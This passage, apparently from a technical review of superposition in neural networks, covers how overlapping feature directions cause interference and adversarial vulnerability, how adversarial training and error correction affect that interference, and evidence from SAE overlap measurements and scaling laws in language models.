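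The theory starts from the linear version of the model, whose best solution is PCA. Suppose the feature values vary in no more than d independent ways, even though there are m > d features. PCA then reconstructs every value exactly, and with values measured from their means, the interference in the read of feature i is

$$(1 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2)\,x_i$$

When features occur together, the interference is proportional to the signal. If a feature's squared length is 0.1, its own value contributes 10% of the value read from the layer, and the correlated features contribute the other 90%. Real text varies in more ways than the layer has dimensions, so some error remains. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove part of that error.

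Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours the PCA solution. Filtering interference requires a direction of length about 1 for each of the m stored features, so the squared lengths add up to about m. For the PCA solution they add up to d, the number of dimensions. With 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, the penalty would be about 10,000 for filtering and 800 for PCA. A narrow layer also favours the PCA solution, because it has too few dimensions to separate the features.

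Prieto and colleagues first tested the effect of width on 12 synthetic features arranged in a cycle like the months, where neighbours tend to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU model placed the features in a circle, as the linear model did. With six to ten dimensions, it paired features that rarely occurred together and pointed the two in opposite directions. With 12, it gave each feature its own dimension.

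The word data produced similar changes. At width 200, words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports, proper names and verbs. The clusters were weaker at width 800 but returned with added weight decay. When blocks covered more text, the shared structure was stronger and a linear reader could reproduce more of the ReLU model's output.

In a layer of width 1,000, the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, which matched how often they occurred together. No two months were orthogonal, yet a linear reader explained 98% of the variance in their values. "Christmas" lay near "December", so "December" raised the value read for "Christmas". When all the months were present, their contributions to that value nearly cancelled.

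The clearest case of helpful interference was the word "Beatles". Given that word alone, the model reconstructed almost nothing. On real passages, it explained more than half of the variance for "Beatles" and for the band members' surnames. In 81% of the validation passages that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the word's reconstruction.

However, most of the words that the model read well still needed a nonlinear reader. In a layer of width 800, a linear reader explained at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that threshold only with a nonlinear reader, and more than half of the vocabulary did not reach it with either.

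Prieto and colleagues found the same clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer that they trained to report which words had appeared so far. The bag-of-words model formed a circle of weekdays when trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. But a circle does not prove that correlations caused it. A network trained to add numbers modulo 113 arranged them in circles because it stored the sines and cosines it needed for the calculation, although no numbers in its data were correlated. Replacing everything outside the directions for these values with its mean left accuracy at 94%, while removing those directions reduced it to 3%.

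### The cost for unusual combinations

A readout that depends on context does worse when the usual context is missing. In a made-up example, suppose a word's own direction contributes 0.8 to the readout, its usual context contributes 0.7, and the bias is −0.7. The total is 0.8 with the usual context and 0.1 without it.

| Word present | Usual context present | Read before bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
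| Yes | Yes | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| No | Yes | 0.7 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The bias that prevents a false positive in the second row also removes most of the signal in the third row. Prieto and colleagues observed this trade-off for "Christmas", whose output was only 0.2 when no other word was present. The effect was stronger for "mbar", a unit of air pressure. Words such as "barometric" improved the reconstruction of "mbar" in every validation passage that contained it, but the model could not reconstruct "mbar" outside that context.

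If such passages are rare, these errors add little to the average loss. They matter more for judging whether a model can handle a new combination of features. A feature can also have a sensible position among related words without being readable. Words with less than 30% of their variance explained still formed clusters by meaning. The layer had stored their general topic but not enough to identify each word.

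In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether overlap between feature directions predicts failures on new combinations. They trained small models on SCAN, a set of synthetic commands that combine actions such as "jump" with modifiers such as "left" and "twice". Each model saw between 4% and 80% of the possible commands. They averaged the activations for each word to estimate its direction, then scored each test command by how much its words' directions overlapped. Accuracy was lowest on the commands with the most overlap and rose almost steadily as overlap decreased.

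Lu and colleagues report the same pattern in language models on questions that combine two facts and on factual recall in different languages. The evidence is correlational, and the averaged activations may mix several features. Their score uses the size of each overlap but not its sign, so it can't distinguish helpful from harmful interference.

### Inputs chosen to make interference add up

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network give a wrong output. Unusual combinations of features can produce such errors. The earlier worst-case width bounds cover an adversary who chooses which k features are active, but an adversary can also change many feature values by tiny amounts.

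Suppose the squared changes to all feature values can add up to at most ε². For a tied linear reader, the largest possible change in the read of feature i is

$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

With orthogonal directions, the limit is ε. In a tight frame of unit vectors, the squared overlaps add up to m/d, so the limit rises to ε√(m/d).

In the layer with a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the list of feature values has length 7.1 when 50 features are active with value 1. An attacker who can adjust every feature value separately, including to slightly below zero, can move a single read by 11 with a change one-tenth as long. This changes the typical feature value by only 0.0007. A random change of the same length would typically move the read by 0.011. An attacker who can only change the pixels of an image or the words of a text has less control.

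Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy models with changes of this relative size. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. This is consistent with the formula, in which the squared change in a read is proportional to m/d.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first released in 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested whether attacks use these overlaps. Their synthetic networks received evidence for several classes, compressed it into fewer dimensions and had to name the class with the most evidence. The correct answer could be computed after any change to the input, so an attack counted only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

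A standard search for attacks found almost the same changes as the theory predicted from the class directions. The cosine similarity between the found and predicted changes was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When every class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded.

Correlations in the data also affected whether an attack on one network worked on another. When inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. A cyclic pattern of correlations linking all the classes led the networks to arrange them almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred.

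In image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues compared how strongly an attack pushed towards each class, other than the original and target classes, with the push that the overlaps predicted. For ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the last layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions that the representation effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. These correlations measure how well overlaps predict the form of an attack, not how often attacks succeed. The synthetic results show that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but Stevinson and colleagues do not argue that it is necessary.

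### Why robust training reduces superposition

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data, paired with the original correct outputs. Elhage and colleagues found that this reduced superposition in their toy model, but removing it entirely required attacks 80% as large as the input. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied the effect in more detail with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They used attacks 10% as large as the average input and weighted clean and attacked inputs equally in the loss.

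The robust networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained at the same sparsity. In one comparison, their average interference was about half as large. They were also often less vulnerable than their amount of superposition would suggest, so how the feature directions are arranged seems to matter, as well as how many there are. Ordinary networks also became less vulnerable when their features switched to opposite pairs, but Gorton and Lewis don't explain why.

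They suggest that ordinary training minimises average interference, while adversarial training minimises something closer to the worst case. This difference changes the value of storing a feature. In a rough calculation for ordinary inputs, a new feature's benefit and interference both scale with its activation probability p′, so a rare feature can still be worth storing.

An attacker can change the new feature's value on any input. The feature's direction adds about 1/d to the sum of squared overlaps for another reader, so an attack can cause about ε²/d more squared error in that read. This increase applies to every attacked input, however rarely the feature occurs naturally. If the feature has importance I and value v when active, its benefit is still only p′Iv². Adversarial training therefore makes rare, unimportant or weakly active features less worth storing.

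Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found that adversarial training does leave more features without a direction than ordinary training. This held at every activation probability tested, from 0.10 to 0.22, in experiments with the same numbers of features and dimensions as those of Gorton and Lewis. The remaining features tended to form pairs with nearly opposite directions.

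Elimadi then multiplied the values of 30 features by 6, making them strong, and the values of 70 features by 0.2, making them weak. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity. Ordinary training dropped none at the two sparsest levels. The result fits the calculation above. A weak feature brings 1/900 of the benefit of a strong one, but if its direction has the same length, it gives an attacker just as much influence over other reads.

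Elimadi's explanation emphasises the features' own reads. An attack can easily change a weak feature's value without changing the correct output, so storing the feature adds to the loss on attacked inputs. Dropping the feature still leaves an error whenever it is active, but the attacker can no longer increase that error through the feature's own read.

The experiment's conditions favoured this idea. With an activation probability of 0.10, the attack size is about 0.9, more than four times the largest value a weak feature could have. Such an attack can overwhelm a weak feature completely, so the exact split into 30 and 70 may not carry over to features whose strengths vary gradually. Elimadi also reports that dropped features had more harmful interference than retained ones. That comparison rescales dropped directions to length 1, but their actual length is below 0.01 and their effect on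 other reads is negligible.

Evidence from larger networks is indirect, because nobody knows their true features. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet18, an image classifier. For a given number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately than those of the ordinary network. Less superposition would explain this, but so could other differences in how the activations vary. In the last stage of the ordinary network, a strong multi-step attack raised the average number of active autoencoder features from 126 to 351, while a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128.

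## Evidence from trained language models

Nobody knows the true features of a trained language model, so researchers have tested predictions they can check with only a few candidate directions or the model's weights. If interference matters in these models, later layers should filter it, the models' directions should overlap by roughly the predicted amount, and the loss should fall as wider layers reduce the overlap.

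### Why noise would build up across layers

A threshold removes noise from a single read, but a language model has dozens of layers. Any layer that computes something from a noisy read also writes some of the noise back to the residual stream with its result. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that this noise could grow exponentially with depth.

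A neuron can compute the AND of two on-off features x and y by outputting ReLU(x + y − 1). If neither feature is active, small errors in x and y don't affect the output, because x + y − 1 is far below zero. If both are active, the errors add. In the worst case the error doubles at each layer, so an initial error of 0.01 grows to 0.64 after six layers of ANDs, which is enough to confuse on with off. Independent random errors grow by a factor of √2 per layer and take 12 layers to reach the same size.

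Hänni and colleagues prevent this by alternating the computing layers with error-correction layers. An error-correction layer takes in on-off features stored in superposition and returns the same features with less interference. A circuit with L steps then needs 2L layers.

The basic operation is rounding. The function ReLU(2z − ½) − ReLU(2z − 1½) gives 0 for any read value z below ¼ and 1 for any above ¾, so it removes errors smaller than ¼. Rounding every feature separately would take two neurons per feature, but a layer in superposition has fewer neurons than features. The construction therefore spreads each feature over a random subset of the neurons, with random signs. When few features are active, most neurons in a subset carry only one active feature and a little noise, which rounding removes. Each feature is read by averaging over its subset, so the few neurons that carry two active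 features add little error.

The proof has several conditions:

- Every feature is on or off. Rounding would destroy the value of a graded feature.
- The layer stores at most about $d^{1.5}$ features, leaving out logarithmic factors. At width 4,096 this is about 262,000.
- For a fixed number of active features, the incoming interference is at most about 1/√d, the typical overlap of two random directions.
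- The layer may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs.

The required width also rises steeply with the number of active features. A circuit with m features at each step, k of them active, needs a width of about $m^{2/3}k^2$. For a million features with 50 active, that is 25 million neurons, more than one per feature. Without the logarithmic factors, the width falls below m only when m exceeds k⁶, which is about 16 billion for k = 50. The theorem therefore shows that error correction is possible in very large networks, but it does not estimate the width a real model would need. Shi and colleagues also note that the published argument for deep circuits is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

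Rounding works only if there is a gap between a feature's off and on values. Hänni and colleagues prove that a threshold can separate each of two features even when no MLP layer, however wide, makes their AND separable. In their example, the input is a point in a square, and each feature is whether one of the coordinates is positive. The AND can't be separated because points can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between off and on, and an MLP layer maps nearby points to nearby outputs.

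The argument also treats interference as random, but in a trained network it may be systematic. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the features that one layer computes may tend to overlap positively. Their contributions to later reads would then add up instead of cancelling.

### Perturbing a model's activations

A feature can be readable from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. Hänni and colleagues show that a wide enough MLP layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of sparse features linearly readable. To test for error correction, researchers therefore have to change the activations and observe what happens in later layers.

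If a model corrects errors, a small change to its activations should have little effect, while a change that resembles an active feature should affect the output. Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus around the activations of GPT-2 small, where small changes barely affected the output. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence of error correction, because small changes in every direction could have little effect even if the model didn't treat features differently from noise.

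Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether candidate feature directions have a special status. Each measurement had four steps:

1. Take the residual-stream vector at layer 2 for the last token of a five-token web text.
2. Rotate the vector towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant.
3. Run the rest of the model and measure how far the residual stream moves at the second-to-last layer. Take the median over 30 texts.
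4. Find the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest rotation for which this movement exceeds a threshold.

They repeated the measurement for mixtures of two directions. The threshold for each pair was half the largest movement that the less effective of the two directions could cause. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the components of a perturbation along the two directions, each divided by the component that breaks the plateau by itself. The perturbations that just break the plateau then lie close to the curve

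$$x_1^{\beta} + x_2^{\beta} = 1$$

(The paper writes the exponent β as p, but this report uses p for activation probability.) At β = 2 the curve is part of a circle, and only the overall size of the perturbation matters. As β grows, the curve bulges towards a square. An equal mixture has to be $2^{1/2-1/\beta}$ times as large as a pure direction to break the plateau. For large β, this factor approaches 1.41, and each direction effectively has an independent threshold.

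If all layers after the perturbation were linear, β would be exactly 2. Under the paper's response model, β = 2 also means the response depends on a quadratic form with at most d nonzero eigenvalues. Such a response can't single out more directions than the layer has dimensions, so error correction for features in superposition requires β above 2.

The experiment compared three kinds of candidate features with three controls. The first kind was contrastive directions, which are differences between average activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The researchers made 33 of these, covering concepts such as gender and wealth, as well as natural and programming languages. The second kind came from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. The third came from the decoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The controls were random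 directions, principal components of the activations (PCA), and averages of activation differences between unrelated texts.

| Directions | Mean β | 95% interval | Median β | Extra size of an equal mixture, at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | −0.5% |
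| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.3% |

The last column follows from the formula for an equal mixture. Differences between unrelated texts are the strictest control because they vary in the same way as real activations and lack only a shared concept.

These figures are for Gemma-2-9B. Contrastive directions also gave values above 2 in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Aya families. The median stayed between 2.11 and 2.50 across all six models and many changes to the layers, texts, thresholds and response measures. β fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2 as the researchers rotated contrastive directions towards random ones.

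The effect is consistent but small, since an equal mixture of two contrastive directions has to be only about 5% larger than a pure direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that true features would show a larger effect. They tested this in a toy network with 1,024 neurons that removes noise from between 4,096 and 16,384 on-off features. True feature directions gave β between 3 and 3.4, while directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6. The contrastive result would therefore be consistent with contrastive directions being imperfect estimates of strongly favoured features. The toy network has an unusual activation function and only two layers, so its exact values may not carry over to language models.

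A β above 2 does not prove superposition, because a network that gave each of d features its own dimension and threshold could also produce it. The contrastive set contains 33 directions, far fewer than the model has dimensions, so it does not rule this out. The MELBO result is weaker evidence than the others because the method selects directions for their large effects, so a mixture of two such directions is likely to have a smaller effect. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest β and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that β above 2 seems necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

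Plateaus may also have a cause other than error correction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that real activations could lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the layer, and that later layers push small deviations back onto it. The experimenters also added the perturbations themselves and did not measure the interference that a model's own features cause, so the experiment does not test the √(k/d) rule.

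### Signs of interference in weights and neurons

Interference should also be visible in the weights that connect features. The effective weight from a feature in one layer to a reader in a later layer is the inner product of the feature's direction and the reader, taken through the matrices between them. When directions overlap, this product is nonzero even for unrelated features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these unwanted connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

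The evidence comes from a one-layer language model. Earlier work had used an SAE to extract its features. For a feature that responds to Hebrew text, the distribution of weights to the output tokens resembles the distribution in a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions. In the toy model, researchers could separate useful weights from interference by removing each weight and checking whether the loss rose. The useful weights were positive in both of two toy models with different random seeds, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. An earlier comparison of two language models showed a similar pattern.

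Useful weights and interference weights can have similar sizes, so discarding small weights does not remove the interference. The language model's feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, has this problem. The same problem appeared in a second toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions.

Olah and colleagues call these results preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in them. The match is a visual resemblance between plots, and the researchers had to stop training the toy models early to get it. In the simpler toy model, the interference weights became more structured once training converged.

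Neurons in Pythia, a family of language models, provide another hint. In a study by Gurnee and colleagues, described by Shi and colleagues, single neurons in early layers responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three neurons separated one compound word almost perfectly from other combinations of its tokens. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this pattern as superposition, but they did not try to show that a layer held more features than neurons.

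### How much the extracted directions overlap

SAE decoders supply many more candidate directions. Borobia and colleagues measured 24 released SAE decoders and 16 MLP output matrices from the language model LFM2.5-350M. The widths ranged from 576 to 4,096, with 4.5 to 85.3 directions per dimension.

For each matrix, they scaled the directions to length 1, found the best linear readers, and divided the average squared interference by the Welch-type lower limit.

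| Directions | Squared interference relative to the limit |
|---|---|
| 7 random sets with matching shapes | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| 10 SAE decoders for a randomly initialised model | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
| 40 matrices from trained models | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |

All 40 matrices from trained models had more squared interference than same-shaped matrices of random directions, by 0.6% to 20%. Noise is proportional to the square root of squared interference, so even a 20% increase means only about 10% more noise.

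The excess comes from sharing the space unevenly. Borobia and colleagues measure each feature's share by its leverage:

$$h_i = w_i^\top \Bigl(\sum_j w_j w_j^\top\Bigr)^{-1} w_i$$

A feature's leverage, $h_i$, is the upper limit on its capacity given earlier. The leverages add up to d, and the smallest possible sum of squared interference coefficients for feature i is $1/h_i - 1$. Average interference is therefore lowest when every feature has a leverage of d/m. Suppose a dictionary has 16 directions per dimension, and half of them have 40% more leverage than average and half have 40% less. Interference increases more for the low-leverage features than it decreases for the others, so the average rises to 1.20 times its value under equal leverage.

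Borobia and colleagues tested whether SAE training causes the unevenness by comparing two sets of SAEs that EleutherAI had trained with the same method on the same data. One set used activations from SmolLM2-135M, and the other used activations from a copy of that model with random weights. In all ten layers, the SAE for the trained model was further above the limit than the SAE for the random-weight copy. The excess therefore seems to reflect what the model had learned. Borobia and colleagues know of no other such pair.

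The measurements do not identify what the model learned that made leverage uneven. Correlated features could have similar directions, as in the word experiments. Unequal importance or frequency could also produce uneven leverage, because toy networks give some features a larger share of a dimension than others. The second explanation would fit the trade-off between benefit and interference, but testing it requires knowing each feature's importance.

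The excess varied widely between layers. In Qwen3-8B it was 20% at layer 17 and 2% at the last layer, while other model families followed different patterns. Dictionary size made much less difference. For one layer of Pythia-160m, the ratio stayed between 1.067 and 1.075 as the number of directions per dimension rose from 5 to 85.

The trained models' dictionaries are slightly worse for linear reading than random dictionaries of the same shape, which get even closer to the limit. A result near the limit is therefore no evidence that training has arranged features efficiently. The trained dictionaries also do worse in a worst-case test, which calculates how many features can be active before some feature can no longer be read by any linear reader with a threshold. That number is 4 to 40 lower for the trained dictionaries than for random ones.

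These results support using random directions to estimate average overlap, but they do not measure noise on real text, because the average covers all pairs of directions, including pairs that never occur together. SAE directions may also differ from the features the model uses. An SAE can split one feature into several, and some of its features may never become active. These dead features still affect the leverage of all the others, so two SAEs that work identically can get different scores. Another reason for caution, which Shi and colleagues cite, is that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

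### Whether smaller overlaps explain lower loss

The loss of language models falls roughly as a power of model size, a pattern known as a neural scaling law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* proposes that much of this fall occurs because feature vectors overlap less in wider models. When only feature j is active, the value read for feature i contains the overlap $w_i \cdot w_j$, which adds its square to the loss. In a layer with d dimensions, the squared overlaps average about 1/d, so the loss from interference should be proportional to 1/d.

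Liu, Liu and Gore tested this in toy networks with 10,240 features, widths d from 8 to 1,024 and an average of one active feature per input. They pushed every feature's direction towards length 1 during training, so that each network stored all its features in superposition. For three very different frequency distributions, the loss fell as $1/d^a$, with a equal to 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. The loss fell faster than $1/d$ when feature frequencies fell more steeply than about $1/\text{rank}^{1.5}$.

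To apply the argument to language models, Liu, Liu and Gore treat each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The model's last matrix, the output head, has one row per token and turns the final residual-stream vector into a score for each. Here m is the vocabulary size and the directions are known, so no SAE is needed. A language model's loss depends on exponentials of these scores, and for small overlaps they can be expanded:

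$$e^{o} \approx 1 + o + \tfrac12 o^2$$

Here o is the score a wrong token gets from its overlap with the right one. Liu, Liu and Gore argue that the sum of the linear terms depends on correlations in language, not on width. The squared terms then give a loss proportional to 1/d.

They examined the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with models from about 100 million to about 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between rows of the output head did fall roughly as 1/d. For the loss they fitted

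$$L = \frac{C}{d^{\,a}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the part that does not depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of language. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. An indirect estimate for the Chinchilla models gave 0.88 ± 0.06. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width removes 47% of the part that depends on size, compared with 50% under an exact 1/d law.

Within this model, the result favours superposition over dropping features. Token frequencies fall roughly in proportion to 1/rank. If language models stored only the most frequent tokens, the loss would follow the total frequency of the tokens left out, and the toy model would predict an exponent near 0.

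The fit does not establish the mechanism. Random rows in the output head would also have squared overlaps of about 1/d, so the overlap measurement shows little about what training does. Shi and colleagues also object that the measurement covers only the head, not the intermediate layers, where features such as "this text is in French" would be stored. They accept the fit as support for one interpretation of the head, but not as an explanation of how loss scales throughout the network.

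Another difficulty is that wider models are usually deeper too. Liu, Liu and Gore acknowledge that the loss must also include errors from processing in the transformer layers. They suggest that designers already choose depth and width so that the two parts of the loss are similar in size, which would make both appear to fall as 1/d. Other theories also predict a loss proportional to 1/d. One treats the parameters of a wide network as many noisy copies doing the same job, so that averaging reduces their error. Liu, Liu and Gore consider that case less relevant to language models.

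*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits the losses of Pythia models with separate terms for width, depth and training time, fixing the width and depth exponents at −1. The fits agree well with the data. Because the exponents are fixed, however, the Pythia fit tests only whether 1/d is compatible with the data, not whether another exponent would fit better. The Pythia models also cover a limited range of sizes, and the paper calls the evidence on width and depth "less strongly conclusive" than the evidence on training time. It reports further support from other model families.

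A stronger test would change the amount of interference directly and check whether the loss changes too. Liu, Liu and Gore mention nGPT, a transformer design that keeps activations and weight rows at length 1. It trains faster and performs better than standard designs, which they attribute to stronger superposition. That explanation is plausible, but nGPT changes much more than the overlap between features.

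Another possible test is how the loss grows with k, the number of active features. Liu, Liu and Gore found that the loss in their toy networks was roughly proportional to k, in experiments with at most about seven active features. Guo and colleagues found this linear growth only in layers too narrow to give every feature a direction. In wider layers, where the loss falls as 1/d, it grew approximately as k². If a language model's loss falls as 1/d for the same reason, its interference loss should grow faster than linearly with k. Researchers can't check this yet because they don't know k for any language model.

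### Unknown numbers of features, activity and importance

Estimates of m, the number of features a layer stores, vary widely. Designers choose the number of features in an SAE. Olah and colleagues report training related dictionaries with tens of millions of features and worry that they may eventually need billions. Hänni and colleagues informally estimate that a network can store and compute with about d² features, or 17 million at width 4,096.

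Indirect measures of superposition also give conflicting results. Gorton and Lewis inferred from SAE reconstructions that adversarial training reduces superposition in an image classifier. Shi and colleagues contrast this with work by Bereska and colleagues, who counted effective features from the spread of SAE activations and found that the count can rise as a network becomes more robust.

The uncertainty about k matters more than the uncertainty about m, because the √(k/d) rule does not depend on m. In many SAEs, researchers also choose k, often setting it to 32 or 64, and Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether most features are sparse. At width 4,096, typical noise would be 0.11 with 50 active features and 0.49 with 1,000. By the earlier estimate for ideal filters, the minimum importance a feature needs to be worth storing would rise from 1.2% of the average to 32%.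 Depending on k, which nobody has measured, the same model could therefore have plenty of room for more features or almost none.

Importance is also difficult to measure. Researchers can approximate feature benefit by removing part of a model and recording how much the loss rises. In the Pythia study by Gurnee and colleagues, removing one neuron that detected French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. But removing a neuron also removes any other features it carries and the interference they cause, so the change in loss combines the benefit and interference that the theory treats separately.
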